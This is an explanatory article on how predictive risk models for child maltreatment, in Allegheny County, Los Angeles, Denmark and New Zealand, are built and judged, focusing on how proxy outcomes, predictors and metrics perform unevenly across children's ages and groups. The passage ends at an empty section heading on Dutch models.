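# Unequal performance across ages and groups in predictive risk models for child maltreatment

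## What child maltreatment risk models predict and how they are judged

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses records about a child and family to estimate the chance of a later event. Child protection agencies, and the researchers who work with them, build such models from past cases. They take what the records showed at one point in time, note what happened to each child over the following months or years, and fit a formula that links the two. They then use the formula to estimate the chance for a new child. Each piece of information the formula uses, such as the child's age or the number of earlier referrals, is called a predictor. A referral is a report of concern about a child to child protection services, called a notification in Denmark and New Zealand.

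Developers almost always train these models to predict a recorded event, called the proxy outcome, because much maltreatment happens out of sight. Some use substantiation, which means a social worker investigated and found sufficient evidence of abuse or neglect. Others use removal, a decision to take a child from home into foster or other care. Both are poor measures of harm because they depend on what agencies do as well as on what happens to children. Deaths and serious injuries are closer measures of harm but are too rare to train on. The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* from FREOPP, an American think tank that favours the models, recommends training on a common outcome and then checking the scores against rarer ones, such as serious injuries, that were not used in training.

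An agency can run a model around birth, before anyone has reported a concern, to find families who might accept a visiting nurse or other voluntary help. It can also run one at referral to help staff decide whether to investigate. The early score covers many children with little on file, and a mistake means a needless offer of help or a missed one. A mistake at referral may lead to a needless investigation or leave a child in danger. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that funds child welfare, lists further uses, including the supervision of investigations already under way.

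The field began with a proposal in New Zealand, where the government's 2012 White Paper for Vulnerable Children described predictive modelling as promising, untried in child maltreatment and ethically risky. According to Social Investment Agency's *Predictive Modelling*, a feasibility study and ethical reviews then concluded that careful implementation could reduce the ethical problems, or that the benefits could plausibly outweigh them. Officials next planned to simulate using a model at referral, with historical cases, before any decision on a live trial. An agency across the Pacific was the first to put a model into daily use.

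### One referral in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, includes Pittsburgh. In 2014 its Department of Human Services (DHS) chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, who had worked on the New Zealand research. DHS hotline staff began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016.

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about two sisters, aged five and nine, who keep coming to school hungry. When a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, the county must start an investigation within 24 hours, whatever any model predicts. Such allegations made up 17% of reports in 2015, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). The teacher's call more likely falls under Pennsylvania's other category, general protective services, where the screener and a supervisor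 can close the referral, send someone to look at the home first, or open an investigation. From April 2010 to early May 2016, before the tool came into use, staff chose to investigate 48% of these referrals.

The screener records who lives in the home, adds any relevant people the caller left out, and matches the names to the county's Data Warehouse, which combines child protection records with those of other services, including mental health, drug and alcohol treatment, and homelessness. Before 2016, screeners could open the same files, but reading them for every parent, sibling and other adult took time, and two screeners could treat the same fact differently. For example, one might give a father's recent trouble with the law a lot of weight while another ignored it.

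Then the screener runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher estimated chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. The developers fitted the first version to nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 pieces of information available (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). That version also predicted whether someone would refer the child again, but the county later dropped that outcome because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

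A policy outside the model uses the score and the children's ages to determine what the screener sees. Under the rules in force in April 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number and preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it shows a low-risk label and preselects closing the referral. If the sisters' referral scores 11, the low-risk label doesn't appear because the five-year-old is too young, so the staff see the 11 and decide without a default.

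Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. Early on, they overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" investigations. During the first year, the software displayed some wrong scores because of a fault. Allegheny County DHS cites research finding that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones displayed. Investigators never learn the score, so it cannot influence their findings about what happened in the home.

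Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but seldom changed their decisions to match. If caseworkers elsewhere respond the same way, errors in very high and very low scores matter most.

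### Tools in use and tools withdrawn

At the end of 2026, only a small number of American agencies run such models. Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the original model as current. Brodsky's *Recognize* (2026), a paper advocating the tools, adds Northampton County in Pennsylvania; Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County; and Idaho, which uses a model statewide. StateScoop's December 2025 article *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* also lists New York City as a user.

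Los Angeles County applies its model after the decision to investigate. Referrals that score in the top tenth and involve a child aged ten or younger get closer supervision. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's spread from three offices in 2021 to the last regional office, which was due to start in late summer 2026. The paper, which the model's developers helped write, reports 23% fewer deaths and near-deaths after these high-risk investigations in the pilot offices than after similar ones elsewhere. That figure measures the combined effect of the score and the extra supervision, so it does not show how evenly the model ranks children of different ages. Since July 2025 three offices have also used low scores to identify referrals that they might close without a full investigation. Staff in all three complained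 that some families scored low only because the files held little about them, even though the caller's account clearly warranted a visit.

In August 2026 ACF awarded $6 million for three-year pilots of predictive analytics in ten more child welfare jurisdictions: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. The pilots had a start date of 30 September, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some will sort hotline calls, and others will work on foster placements or paperwork.

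Several agencies have gone the other way:

- Los Angeles County began testing an earlier system, AURA, in 2014 and dropped it three years later because it produced thousands of false positives, as StateScoop's *Won’t somebody think of the children* recounts.
- Illinois ended its Rapid Safety Feedback program in December 2017. The agency's director told reporters that it "didn't seem to be predicting much", in the words that Associated Press (2017) carried.
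- Oregon adopted a hotline tool modelled on Allegheny's in 2018, and Willamette Week (2022) reported that the state would stop using it by the end of June 2022. Its replacement, according to PBS, was Structured Decision Making, a manual assessment that many other agencies use.

### The measures, with 1,000 invented children

Agencies that kept their models and agencies that dropped them both cited accuracy, a term that covers several different measurements. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 referred children, 100 enter care within two years, and a model flags 150 of the 1,000 as high risk.

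| | Removed within two years | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of children who have the proxy outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The true positive rate is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of children without the outcome whom the model flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who have the outcome, here 60 of 150, or 40%. A model with a false positive rate of only 10% can be wrong about most of the children it flags because children without the outcome far outnumber those with it.

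Positive predictive value depends on the base rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 children enter care and the true and false positive rates stay the same, the model flags 30 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Its positive predictive value then drops from 40% to 24%.

Accuracy, the share of all children whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide to performance when the outcome is uncommon. The model in the table classifies 870 of 1,000 children correctly, or 87%, but a model that flagged nobody would be correct for 90%.

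Researchers therefore usually lead with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen child with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table has 100 children who were removed and 900 who were not, which gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the model gives only two scores, high and low, the removed child has the higher score in 60 × 810 = 48,600 pairs and the lower score in 40 × 90 = 3,600. The remaining 37,800 pairs are ties and count as half each, so the AUC is (48,600 + 18,900) / 90,000 = 0.75. Because the AUC summarizes the whole ranking, it doesn't show how many children an agency will wrongly flag at the particular threshold it picks.

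The Los Angeles model's AUC of 0.830 means that if you pair a child who later entered care with one who did not, the child who entered care has the higher score in 83% of pairs. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, who know these models well, misstate it as the model classifying 83% of test cases correctly, which would be its accuracy. The invented model has an AUC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 87%, and neither number can be calculated from the other.

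Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome. If the invented model gives each flagged child a 40% risk, it is well calibrated for them, since 60 of the 150 did enter care. If it gives each of them an 80% risk, the prediction is double the observed rate. The AUC is the same in both cases because the children are ranked in the same order, so a model with a high AUC can still be badly wrong about how likely the outcome is.

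### Risk deciles and the New Zealand benefit model

Agencies usually show staff how a case ranks by predicted risk rather than its predicted probability. They sort cases by predicted risk and divide them into equal groups, commonly ten groups called deciles. Decile 10 contains the tenth of cases with the highest scores.

*Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (2013), which followed New Zealand's proposal, shows how far a case's rank by risk score can differ from its probability of maltreatment. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues wanted to find families for early, voluntary help. They linked benefit and child protection records for 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families received a benefit at some point between the start of the pregnancy and the child's second birthday. The proxy outcome was substantiated maltreatment by age five,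 and the base rate was 13.3%. The model produced a new score whenever a caregiver started a benefit, changed to another type, or reported a change in who was caring for the child. Each of these events began a new period, or "spell", which counted as one case.

The team began with 224 predictors, mostly about the main caregiver and their partner; only 18% concerned the child. They fitted the model to a random 70% of the data, discarding predictors that added little until 132 remained, and tested it on the other 30%. Testing on separate cases helps detect overfitting, where a model fits its training data closely but predicts new cases poorly. The AUC was 76%, or 0.76 on the scale used here.

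By decile of the child's first spell, the share of children with substantiated maltreatment by age five ran as follows in six of the ten deciles:

| Decile | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiated (%) | 1.7 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 14.4 | 28.5 | 47.8 |

A child in decile 9 had a 28.5% chance of substantiated maltreatment by age five, not 90%. Risk also rises unevenly, by two percentage points between the lowest two deciles and nineteen between the highest two. In the top decile, slightly more than half the children had no substantiated maltreatment by that age. These figures come from the full sample, including the cases used to fit the model, so they may slightly overstate its performance. Deciles also can't be compared directly between places. In Los Angeles, 56.9% of children in the top decile entered care within two years, but that is a different outcome, measured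 among children already under investigation.

A ranking was enough for the New Zealand purpose. Vaithianathan and colleagues used British costs for a nurse-visiting programme and a trial in which it cut maltreatment by 46%. They estimated that each case of maltreatment avoided would cost £26,000 if the nurses visited only the top decile, against £99,000 if they visited every family on benefits. But the riskiest tenth of spells contained only 24.7% of the children who later had substantiated maltreatment, so visiting only that tenth would have missed three in four of these children.

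Illinois presented children's risk rankings as probabilities. The Rapid Safety Feedback model scored children from 1 to 100, and caseworkers were told that more than 4,000 children had a "90 percent" probability of death or serious injury, as Gizmodo reported from a Chicago Tribune investigation. The developer, Eckerd Connects, defended the model and blamed errors in the state's data. But it regretted language suggesting that the model could predict the probability of harm, according to the Associated Press' *Illinois child welfare to end use of predictive program*.

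### Why one overall figure can mislead

All the figures so far describe children taken together, and so does the procedure that fits a model. It searches for the weights on the predictors that make the average error over all training cases as small as possible. (Some methods, including the one behind the Los Angeles model, add a penalty for complexity.) For children in several groups, that average is

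overall error = (share in group 1 × error in group 1) + (share in group 2 × error in group 2) + …

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training cases are older children and 100 are infants, and a change in the model's weights would lower the average error by 0.010 for older children and raise it by 0.080 for infants. The overall error would change by −0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.080 = −0.001. Because the overall error falls, the training procedure makes the change, even though the average error rises eight times as much for infants as it falls for older children.

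How well a model fits a group depends partly on the group's size and partly on how informative its records are. If the records contain strong predictors, a small change in the model's weights removes a lot of error, so fitting favors those predictors. If the records are nearly empty, changing the weights removes little error, and the group ends up with weights that suit other groups. Repeated contact adds to the imbalance. In the New Zealand data, a child with three benefit spells counted three times. A flexible model can learn different patterns for infants and teenagers, but only if it has enough cases of each.

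The overall AUC can also mask poor performance in a small group, because most of the pairs it compares involve children from the largest groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that ethnicity had very little influence on their model's performance, but that result is an average over nearly 58,000 children and would change little if the model ranked one small group of them badly.

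## Choosing the outcome when services treat ages differently

Testing a model separately on each group would reveal poor ranking that doesn't show in the overall AUC. But the test would still compare the scores with a proxy outcome such as removal from home, and an agency may remove a baby and a teenager for different reasons. A model can predict the agency's decisions accurately at both ages and still misjudge which children are suffering harm.

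Even with better records, models still need a proxy outcome. Denmark keeps registers on its whole population, but Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, found no variable in those registers that measures maltreatment directly. Homicide is an outcome that is hard to dispute, but only five children in Denmark died that way in 2019. Counts of deaths also depend on official practice. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire (2026) attributed a large fall in Maryland's recorded maltreatment deaths in 2024 to a change of definition.

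Recorded outcomes also depend on the decisions of referrers, caseworkers and judges. Keddell's *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) cites a New Zealand study in which the local office was the fourth strongest of 15 predictors of substantiation, after the researchers allowed for the other variables. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026) similarly argues that American counts of reports and victims rise and fall with state policy and practice.

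### From harm to a record

Harm appears in the data only after someone notices it and refers the child, and the agency then investigates and acts. The child's age affects each of these steps.

Whether a baby is referred depends on the adults who see it. *Opportunities for prevention and intervention with young children* (Fallon, Ma and colleagues, 2013) examined 1,203 Canadian investigations of infants under one and found that the main sources of referral were hospitals, the police and people with no professional role. Once children start school, a teacher sees them most weekdays. In Denmark, schools made 22.5% of referrals in 2018, while day care made 5.9%.

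Teachers report cases of maltreatment that would otherwise go unreported. Benson, Fitzpatrick and Bondurant (2025), in *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic*, found this in 14 years of American reports using two methods, one based on the birthday cut-off for starting school and the other on dates in the school calendar. Children just either side of a cut-off should be much alike apart from their contact with school, so a jump in reports at that point measures what schools add. A four-year-old and a six-year-old in equal danger are therefore not equally likely to be referred.

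Older children can also report maltreatment themselves, although many never do. Guastaferro and Shipe (2023) point out in *Child Maltreatment Types by Age* that sexual and psychological abuse often come to light only when the victim tells someone. In their analysis of 27.6 million US allegations from 2011 to 2020, children under five accounted for 34–38% of neglect allegations but only 17–23% of sexual abuse allegations.

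In the same analysis, children aged 5 to 11 account for the largest share of most kinds of allegation, which Guastaferro and Shipe link partly to school. Some of the difference arises because this middle group spans seven years of age and the youngest group only five. For physical abuse, the middle group's share is about 42%, or 6% per year of age, and the youngest group's is about 28%, or 5.6% per year. For neglect, the youngest group has the higher share per year of age.

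Once a referral arrives, investigators have to decide whether the facts amount to maltreatment. Leaving a toddler alone without food for a day is plainly neglect, but a sixteen-year-old can prepare their own food. Guastaferro and Shipe caution that the usual definition of neglect, a failure to meet basic needs, may not carry over to adolescents who can meet some of those needs themselves. A teenager's referral may not allege that anyone harmed them. For example, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) report in *Failing Our Youngest*, an audit of an earlier Danish tool called Decision Support, that Danish authorities class three kinds of referral as severe: physical or sexual abuse of the child, substance abuse by a parent, and a crime committed by the child.

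The last step is the agency's response. In the Canadian infant cases, the caregiver's own problems, such as drug use or poor mental health, best predicted whether the agency kept the case open for further services. *Risk factors and services for child maltreatment among infants and young children* (Palusci, 2011) compared ages directly, using confirmed reports from 22 American states between 2003 and 2007. Children under five received more services and had less recurrence than older children. Recurrence meant a second confirmed report, which is another service event, so the lower figure could mean that the extra services worked or that harm continued unreported. The study tested no predictive model, so it is evidence that agencies treat the ages differently, not that any model ranks children more accurately at some ages than at others.

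Records can show very different age patterns depending on who kept them. In Danish national statistics, Hansen and colleagues found that referrals and placements outside the home both tended to rise with age, with rank correlations of 0.7 and 0.97 respectively (1 means a rise at every step, and 0 means no consistent trend). American records of confirmed victims show the opposite pattern. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* gives a rate of 21.0 per 1,000 for children under one, compared with 7.4 for all children. British family doctors also recorded the most concern about the youngest children. In *Variation in Recorded Child Maltreatment Concerns in UK Primary Care Records*, the 2010 rate of maltreatment-related entries for infants was just over four times the rate for the oldest children.

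A model trained on Danish placements would predict that risk rises through the teens, while one trained on American confirmed reports would predict that it peaks in the first year of life. Some difference is expected, because placements and confirmed reports are different events and the data come from different countries.

### Removal as the outcome in Denmark

Rosholm and colleagues knew about this problem when they chose removal as the outcome. Danish services received 195,639 referrals between April 2016 and December 2017. The researchers excluded referrals about unborn children, anyone over 17, and children who were missing from the registers or left the country within four months. That left 173,044 referrals about 90,644 children, whose average age was just under ten.

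The proxy outcome was removal within four months, the time the law allows for an investigation, and its base rate was 3.6%. Rosholm and colleagues argued that removal usually follows the most serious maltreatment and happens often enough to train a model on. They decided against other bad outcomes partly because some make no sense at certain ages, and partly because their dates in the registers are too imprecise. Illness, for instance, is recorded by year, so a researcher can't tell whether it came before or after the referral.

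They trained four kinds of model on 70% of the referrals and tested them on the rest, keeping all children of the same mother on one side of the split so that training on one child couldn't inflate a model's accuracy on a sibling. The best was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its AUC was 0.87 with all the register data and 0.86 with only the data caseworkers can legally use.

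Most Danish removals involve teenagers or babies shortly after birth, so Rosholm and colleagues caution that the model may assign higher risk to those ages, even though maltreatment can occur at other ages "to a similar extent". Age influenced the predictions more than any other variable. The team repeated the analysis with "age-neutralized" scores and reports that its conclusions held.

The description of two peaks is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.97, which allows only a modest peak at birth. If the national statistics include children who have been in care for years, their numbers would accumulate with age, unlike new removals. The sample may also understate the early peak, because it excludes babies who were referred during pregnancy and removed at birth, unless they were referred again after birth.

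No one knows what the age pattern should be, either. Rosholm and colleagues have no direct measure to support the phrase "to a similar extent", and the gravest harm is concentrated in infancy. Children under one made up 44% of the estimated 2,000 American maltreatment deaths in 2023, according to USAFacts' *How many children experience abuse or neglect in the US?* An agency that mainly wants to prevent deaths would want a model that ranks infants high, but one worried about long-term neglect might not.

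### How long to follow each child

The developer must choose a deadline as well as an event. With a four-month limit, a child whom the authorities remove in month five counts as not removed. In the Danish test data, removal followed 3.4% of referrals within four months and another 2.0% in the next four. Rosholm and colleagues treat late interventions as cases that caseworkers initially got wrong, and more than 60% of the late removals had scores in the top two deciles. Some of those families' situations may have worsened only after the investigation ended.

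Barmomanesh (2025), in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, a doctoral thesis, tested the effect of the deadline on different groups of New Zealand children. The data covered children whom someone had referred between April 2017 and March 2018, counting only the first referral for each child. The proxy outcome was much broader than in Denmark. A child had it if any of these followed:

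- a substantiated finding of maltreatment
- a social worker's recommendation of a family group conference, where relatives and the agency make a plan for the child, or a written agreement with the family
- a further referral that the agency accepted for action.

The base rate was 47% over two years, 54% over three and 58% over four. One in 28 Danish referrals was followed by removal, so "high-risk" means something very different in the two studies.

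Barmomanesh fitted a separate model for each period, using LASSO logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes with a penalty that discards weak predictors. The AUC rose from 0.696 over two years to 0.720 over three and 0.721 over four. To measure calibration, the thesis sorts the children in a group into bins by predicted risk and takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more children:

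calibration error = sum over bins of (share of children in bin × |observed rate − average predicted risk|)

The results, in percentage points, were:

| Group | Two years | Three years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 4.83 | 6.16 | 4.53 |
| Ages 1–4 | 2.35 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Ages 5–8 | 1.74 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Ages 9–12 | 2.45 | 2.23 | 1.98 |
| Over 12 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Girls | 1.61 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
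| Boys | 1.41 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| Māori | 1.26 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Pacific | 3.84 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| NZ European and others | 2.95 | 2.59 | 1.26 |

Newborns had the largest error of any age group over every period. Barmomanesh chose the four-year period, which gave the highest AUC and the smallest gap between the best and worst age groups. But that gap shrank only from 3.09 points to 2.65, while the error for children aged one to four grew by one point. The gap between girls and boys nearly closed, but both had larger errors than over two years.

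The gap between ethnic groups was smallest over three years. Pacific children had the largest error throughout. Over four years, the "NZ European and others" group had a smaller error than Māori children, although the thesis describes Māori children as having the smallest error throughout.

Some of these differences may not be real. The oldest group changes from column to column because Barmomanesh lowered the age limit from 16 to 15 and then 14 so that the agency's records would cover the whole follow-up. "Over 12" means ages 13 to 16 in the first column but 13 and 14 in the last. Small groups also tend to score worse on this measure, because chance shifts each bin's observed rate more in small groups and the formula counts every gap as positive. Since the formula ignores the direction of each gap, the figures also don't show whether the model overstated or understated the risk to newborns.

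A longer follow-up also changes which adults see the child. New Zealand children usually start school at five, so a newborn followed for four years does not reach school in that time, while a three-year-old spends about half of the four years there. The three-year-old therefore has many more chances of being referred again.

### Two ways for a score to be wrong

The errors for newborns in the thesis are calibration errors, measured against the proxy outcome. Any developer with held-out cases can find such errors by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes at each age.

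The Danish warning concerns a different failure, in which the score matches a proxy outcome that does not measure harm accurately. In a hypothetical agency, 1,000 infants and 1,000 teenagers are referred, and 100 children in each group are seriously maltreated. The agency removes 40 of the maltreated infants and no other infants. It removes 80 of the maltreated teenagers and another 40 teenagers whose families could no longer cope with their offending. A model that gives every infant a 4% risk of removal and every teenager a 12% risk is perfectly calibrated for both ages. But the teenagers' score is three times as high, even though the rate of serious maltreatment is 10% in both groups.

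Ordinary validation can't detect this because it compares predictions with removals, and the two match. If the model had given infants a 2% risk, the same check would have revealed the error, because it would have shown 20 predicted removals and 40 actual ones. More data or a more flexible model would only make the predictions match the agency's decisions more closely.

Finding the second kind of error requires a measure of harm from outside the agency, and the gap between that measure and the agency's records can be wide. Keddell compares a New Zealand birth cohort in which 10% of children had a substantiated finding with a long-running study in which 10% had "definitely" been abused and a further 27% "probably" had. The two studies covered different people, so the comparison is rough, and it doesn't show at which ages the records miss the most harm.

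### When the score helps to produce the outcome

The problem can grow once an agency starts using the model. Suppose a fifteen-year-old gets a high score largely because past removals were common at that age. The score makes the caseworker more worried, so she arranges a removal, which goes into the records as the event the model predicted. Hansen and colleagues call this self-validation. The model would look accurate to an evaluator whether or not the teenager had been in danger.

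Low scores can also be self-confirming. Keddell describes a referral that staff close, after which the abuse continues and nobody reports it again. The records show no later event, so the low score counts as correct, and the next version of the model is trained on that error. This could easily happen with a baby at home, who can't tell anyone about the abuse and has no teacher who might report it.

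Rosholm and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is retrained on decisions it has influenced, its predictive power could appear to rise even though it detects maltreatment no better. This problem does not affect their own results, because Danish caseworkers were not using such models when they made the decisions in the data.

The effect is stronger the more closely staff follow the scores. It would be weak among caseworkers like those in Wildeman's transcripts, who seldom followed them. Hiding the score from investigators, as Allegheny County does, removes only its direct influence. A high score can still lead to an investigation, in which the agency may find grounds for removal that it would otherwise have missed.

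### Checking scores against crime, injury and illness

Developers reply that if a model trained on removals had learned only caseworkers' habits, its scores should have little connection with events that caseworkers don't control. Rosholm and colleagues therefore compared their model's scores with eight outcomes from 2018, after the last referral in the sample: criminal charges, being the victim of a crime, physical illness, fractures, mental illness, diagnosed anxiety, damaged teeth and unauthorized absence from school.

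All eight were more common or more severe among children with higher scores. The odds of a criminal charge (the chance of a charge divided by the chance of no charge) were 8.44 times as high for referrals in the top two deciles as for those in the bottom two (95% confidence interval 6.01 to 11.87). The odds of being the victim of a crime were 5.91 times as high.

Removal might cause some of this trouble by disrupting a child's schooling or harming their mental health. Rosholm and colleagues therefore looked separately at referrals after which services took no action for four months, and found very similar patterns. This is good evidence that the model picks up adversity as well as agency habits. They do not claim that it predicts maltreatment itself, and they call the association a necessary but not sufficient condition.

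There is much less evidence for babies. Danish children can't face criminal charges before 15, and the absence figures cover ages 6 to 16. The team's further checks on well-being and personality rely partly on surveys in schools. Anxiety diagnoses and tooth decay are of little use in the first months of life. The remaining measures for an infant are mainly illness, fractures and reported crimes against the child.

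Two of those three, fractures and physical illness, also differ least between children who were referred and removed and children who had not been referred. Among Danish children in 2017, services had charges on record for 15.3% of the first group and 0.4% of the second, a ratio of almost 40. The figures were 18.3% and 11.5% for fractures and 49.5% and 28.6% for physical illness, so both ratios were below two. Children break bones while playing as well as through abuse, and pooling the ages hides the fact that a fracture is far more suspicious in a baby who can't yet crawl than in a ten-year-old.

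Pooling ages can also create an association that doesn't exist within any age group. A model that used only age would score teenagers above toddlers, and because teenagers have more diagnosed mental illness, its scores would appear to predict mental illness. The published charts combine all ages for every outcome except charges and school absence. The age-neutralized analysis partly addresses this problem, but it can't measure outcomes that infants don't have.

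A fairer check would compare high-scoring and low-scoring children of about the same age, using harms that can occur at that age. For infants, a developer could use hospital admissions for injury or family doctors' records, which in Britain contain many concerns about children this young. Neither measures harm perfectly, because a parent has to bring the child in and a doctor has to recognize the harm. But doctors and caseworkers miss different children, so a low-scoring baby with a suspicious fracture would still appear in medical records even if caseworkers had missed the case.

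## Choosing predictors when information and risk factors change with age

A fifteen-year-old's file may hold ten years of referrals, school reports and earlier services, while a three-week-old's holds a birth record and whatever agencies already know about the parents. A model can predict risk poorly for babies because the records lack the information that distinguishes those in danger from the rest, or because a predictor has a different relationship with the outcome for babies than for teenagers. More data can supply missing information, but if the relationship differs, the model has to let the predictor count differently at each age.

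### Two small regressions

Suppose a model predicts removal from the number of earlier referrals alone:

predicted risk = 2% + 3% × earlier referrals

A teenager with four earlier referrals gets a predicted risk of 14%. Newborns have no earlier referrals, so they all get 2%. Even if 2% is the right average for newborns, the model cannot rank them, so its AUC among them is 0.5. Changing the weight on earlier referrals or training on newborns alone would not help, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. Only a new predictor, such as a parent's drug treatment, could distinguish newborns at higher risk from those at lower risk.

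Now suppose the agency knows for every child whether a parent receives treatment for depression. There are 1,000 infants and 1,000 teenagers, and a fifth of each group have such a parent. With invented removal rates, three of the possible columns look like this:

| | Actual rate (%) | Model using treatment only (%) | Model using treatment and age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant, no treatment | 2 | 4 | 3 |
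| Infant, parent in treatment | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Teenager, no treatment | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Teenager, parent in treatment | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Treatment goes with ten extra points of risk for infants and none for teenagers, and the pooled regression settles on five for everyone. Adding age as a separate predictor raises or lowers a whole age group together, so treatment still adds five points at both ages, and the estimate for teenagers with a parent in treatment gets worse. The remedy is an interaction term, which multiplies two predictors together:

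predicted risk = 2% + 10% × treatment + 4% × teenager − 10% × treatment × teenager

Here "treatment" and "teenager" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula reproduces all four rates without any new data. With enough cases, tree-based models such as XGBoost can find this kind of pattern automatically by splitting on age and then on treatment.

A developer can therefore look for the cause of poor performance for a group by changing the model and the records separately. If a more flexible model predicts better for that group from the same records, the simpler model was using them badly. If predictions improve only when new records are added, the original records lacked the necessary information.

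### Danish children with no service history

Rosholm and colleagues ran a similar test, training each of their models once on the data that caseworkers can legally use and once on the full registers. The caseworkers' data cover who made the referral and why, the household and its moves, and the child's history with the local authority. The full registers add the child's health, schooling and criminal record, the parents' education, work, income and criminal record, and any history with other Danish authorities.

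The AUCs below come from the same test referrals, split by whether the child had any earlier involvement with child protection. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals for XGBoost.

| Model and data | No history | Some history |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, caseworkers' data | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Logistic regression, full registers | 0.838 | 0.805 |
| XGBoost, caseworkers' data | 0.859 (0.818–0.900) | 0.816 (0.806–0.827) |
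| XGBoost, full registers | 0.903 (0.873–0.932) | 0.833 (0.824–0.842) |

With XGBoost, the full registers raised the AUC by 0.044 for children with no history and by 0.016 for the others. With ordinary logistic regression, the gain for children with no history was only 0.016, so most of their benefit appeared only with a flexible model. Both problems seem to affect these children.

Rosholm and colleagues conclude that caseworkers lack information about new families. That is plausible, but it rests on few cases. Removal followed only 0.65% of the 17,778 test referrals about children with no history, or about 116 referrals. The AUC intervals for the two XGBoost versions overlap widely for this group and slightly for children with a history. The gain could still be real, because both versions scored the same referrals and the difference between their AUCs may be estimated more precisely than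 either AUC. An interval for that difference would be a better test.

Some children with no history are also teenagers referred for the first time, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about babies. The AUC is unexpectedly higher for the children about whom less is known. A first referral that ends in removal within four months is probably an extreme case, which would make it easier to identify.

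The same study shows how a short list of predictors can seem adequate overall but work poorly for these children. A LASSO model with only seven predictors had an AUC of about 0.82. Six of the predictors concern recent referrals, preventive services and removals, and the other is whether the child lives with at least one parent. Rosholm and colleagues take this result as a sign that countries without detailed registers could use such models. But the six history predictors have the same values for every child with no history, so the model can rank these children only by whether they live with a parent. The overall AUC stays high because two-thirds of the referrals concern previously referred children, and because the model can still rank those children above children referred for the first time.

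Age is not one of the seven predictors, although it was the most influential in XGBoost. This is probably because removals in Denmark are most common just after birth and in the teens, and a single weight on age can't raise predicted risk for both the youngest and the oldest children.

The meaning of a count of past events depends on the child's age. Barmomanesh counted New Zealand children's earlier contacts over the past three, six and twelve months, the past two years, and before that. A count of zero referrals in the past two years covers two full years for a ten-year-old but only ten weeks for a ten-week-old. Parents' records don't have this problem, and Barmomanesh looked back five years and further for their criminal, mental health and addiction histories.

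### Finding a new child's relatives

An agency may already hold useful information about a baby's relatives without knowing that they are related to the baby. In *Using family network data in child protection services*, James, McLeod and colleagues (2019) studied a New Zealand database in which social workers had recorded nearly five million relationships. The social workers usually entered a relationship only after a serious event. So when a child was first referred, the database might include a half-brother with a substantiated finding of abuse but not show that the two children were related.

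The team simulated a link to birth records by backdating each parent, child and sibling relationship to the birth of the younger person. Events kept their true dates, so later events involving a relative didn't count. The outcome, measured over two years, resembled the broad one in Barmomanesh's thesis. The AUC of the best four-predictor model rose from 0.593 to 0.635 for 200,770 first referrals, but only from 0.636 to 0.653 for later referrals.

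As in Denmark, the extra information helped most for children with no recorded history of their own. The simulation may overstate the gain. A relationship could be backdated only if a social worker eventually recorded it, which was more likely if the child's case became serious, so the predictors could have included some information from the future. James and colleagues left out the size of the simulated network for a related reason, but the number of relatives with a child protection record could have some of the same bias. A real birth register would give a less biased estimate because it lists siblings whether or not anything goes wrong.

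### Dutch predictions from before birth to age two

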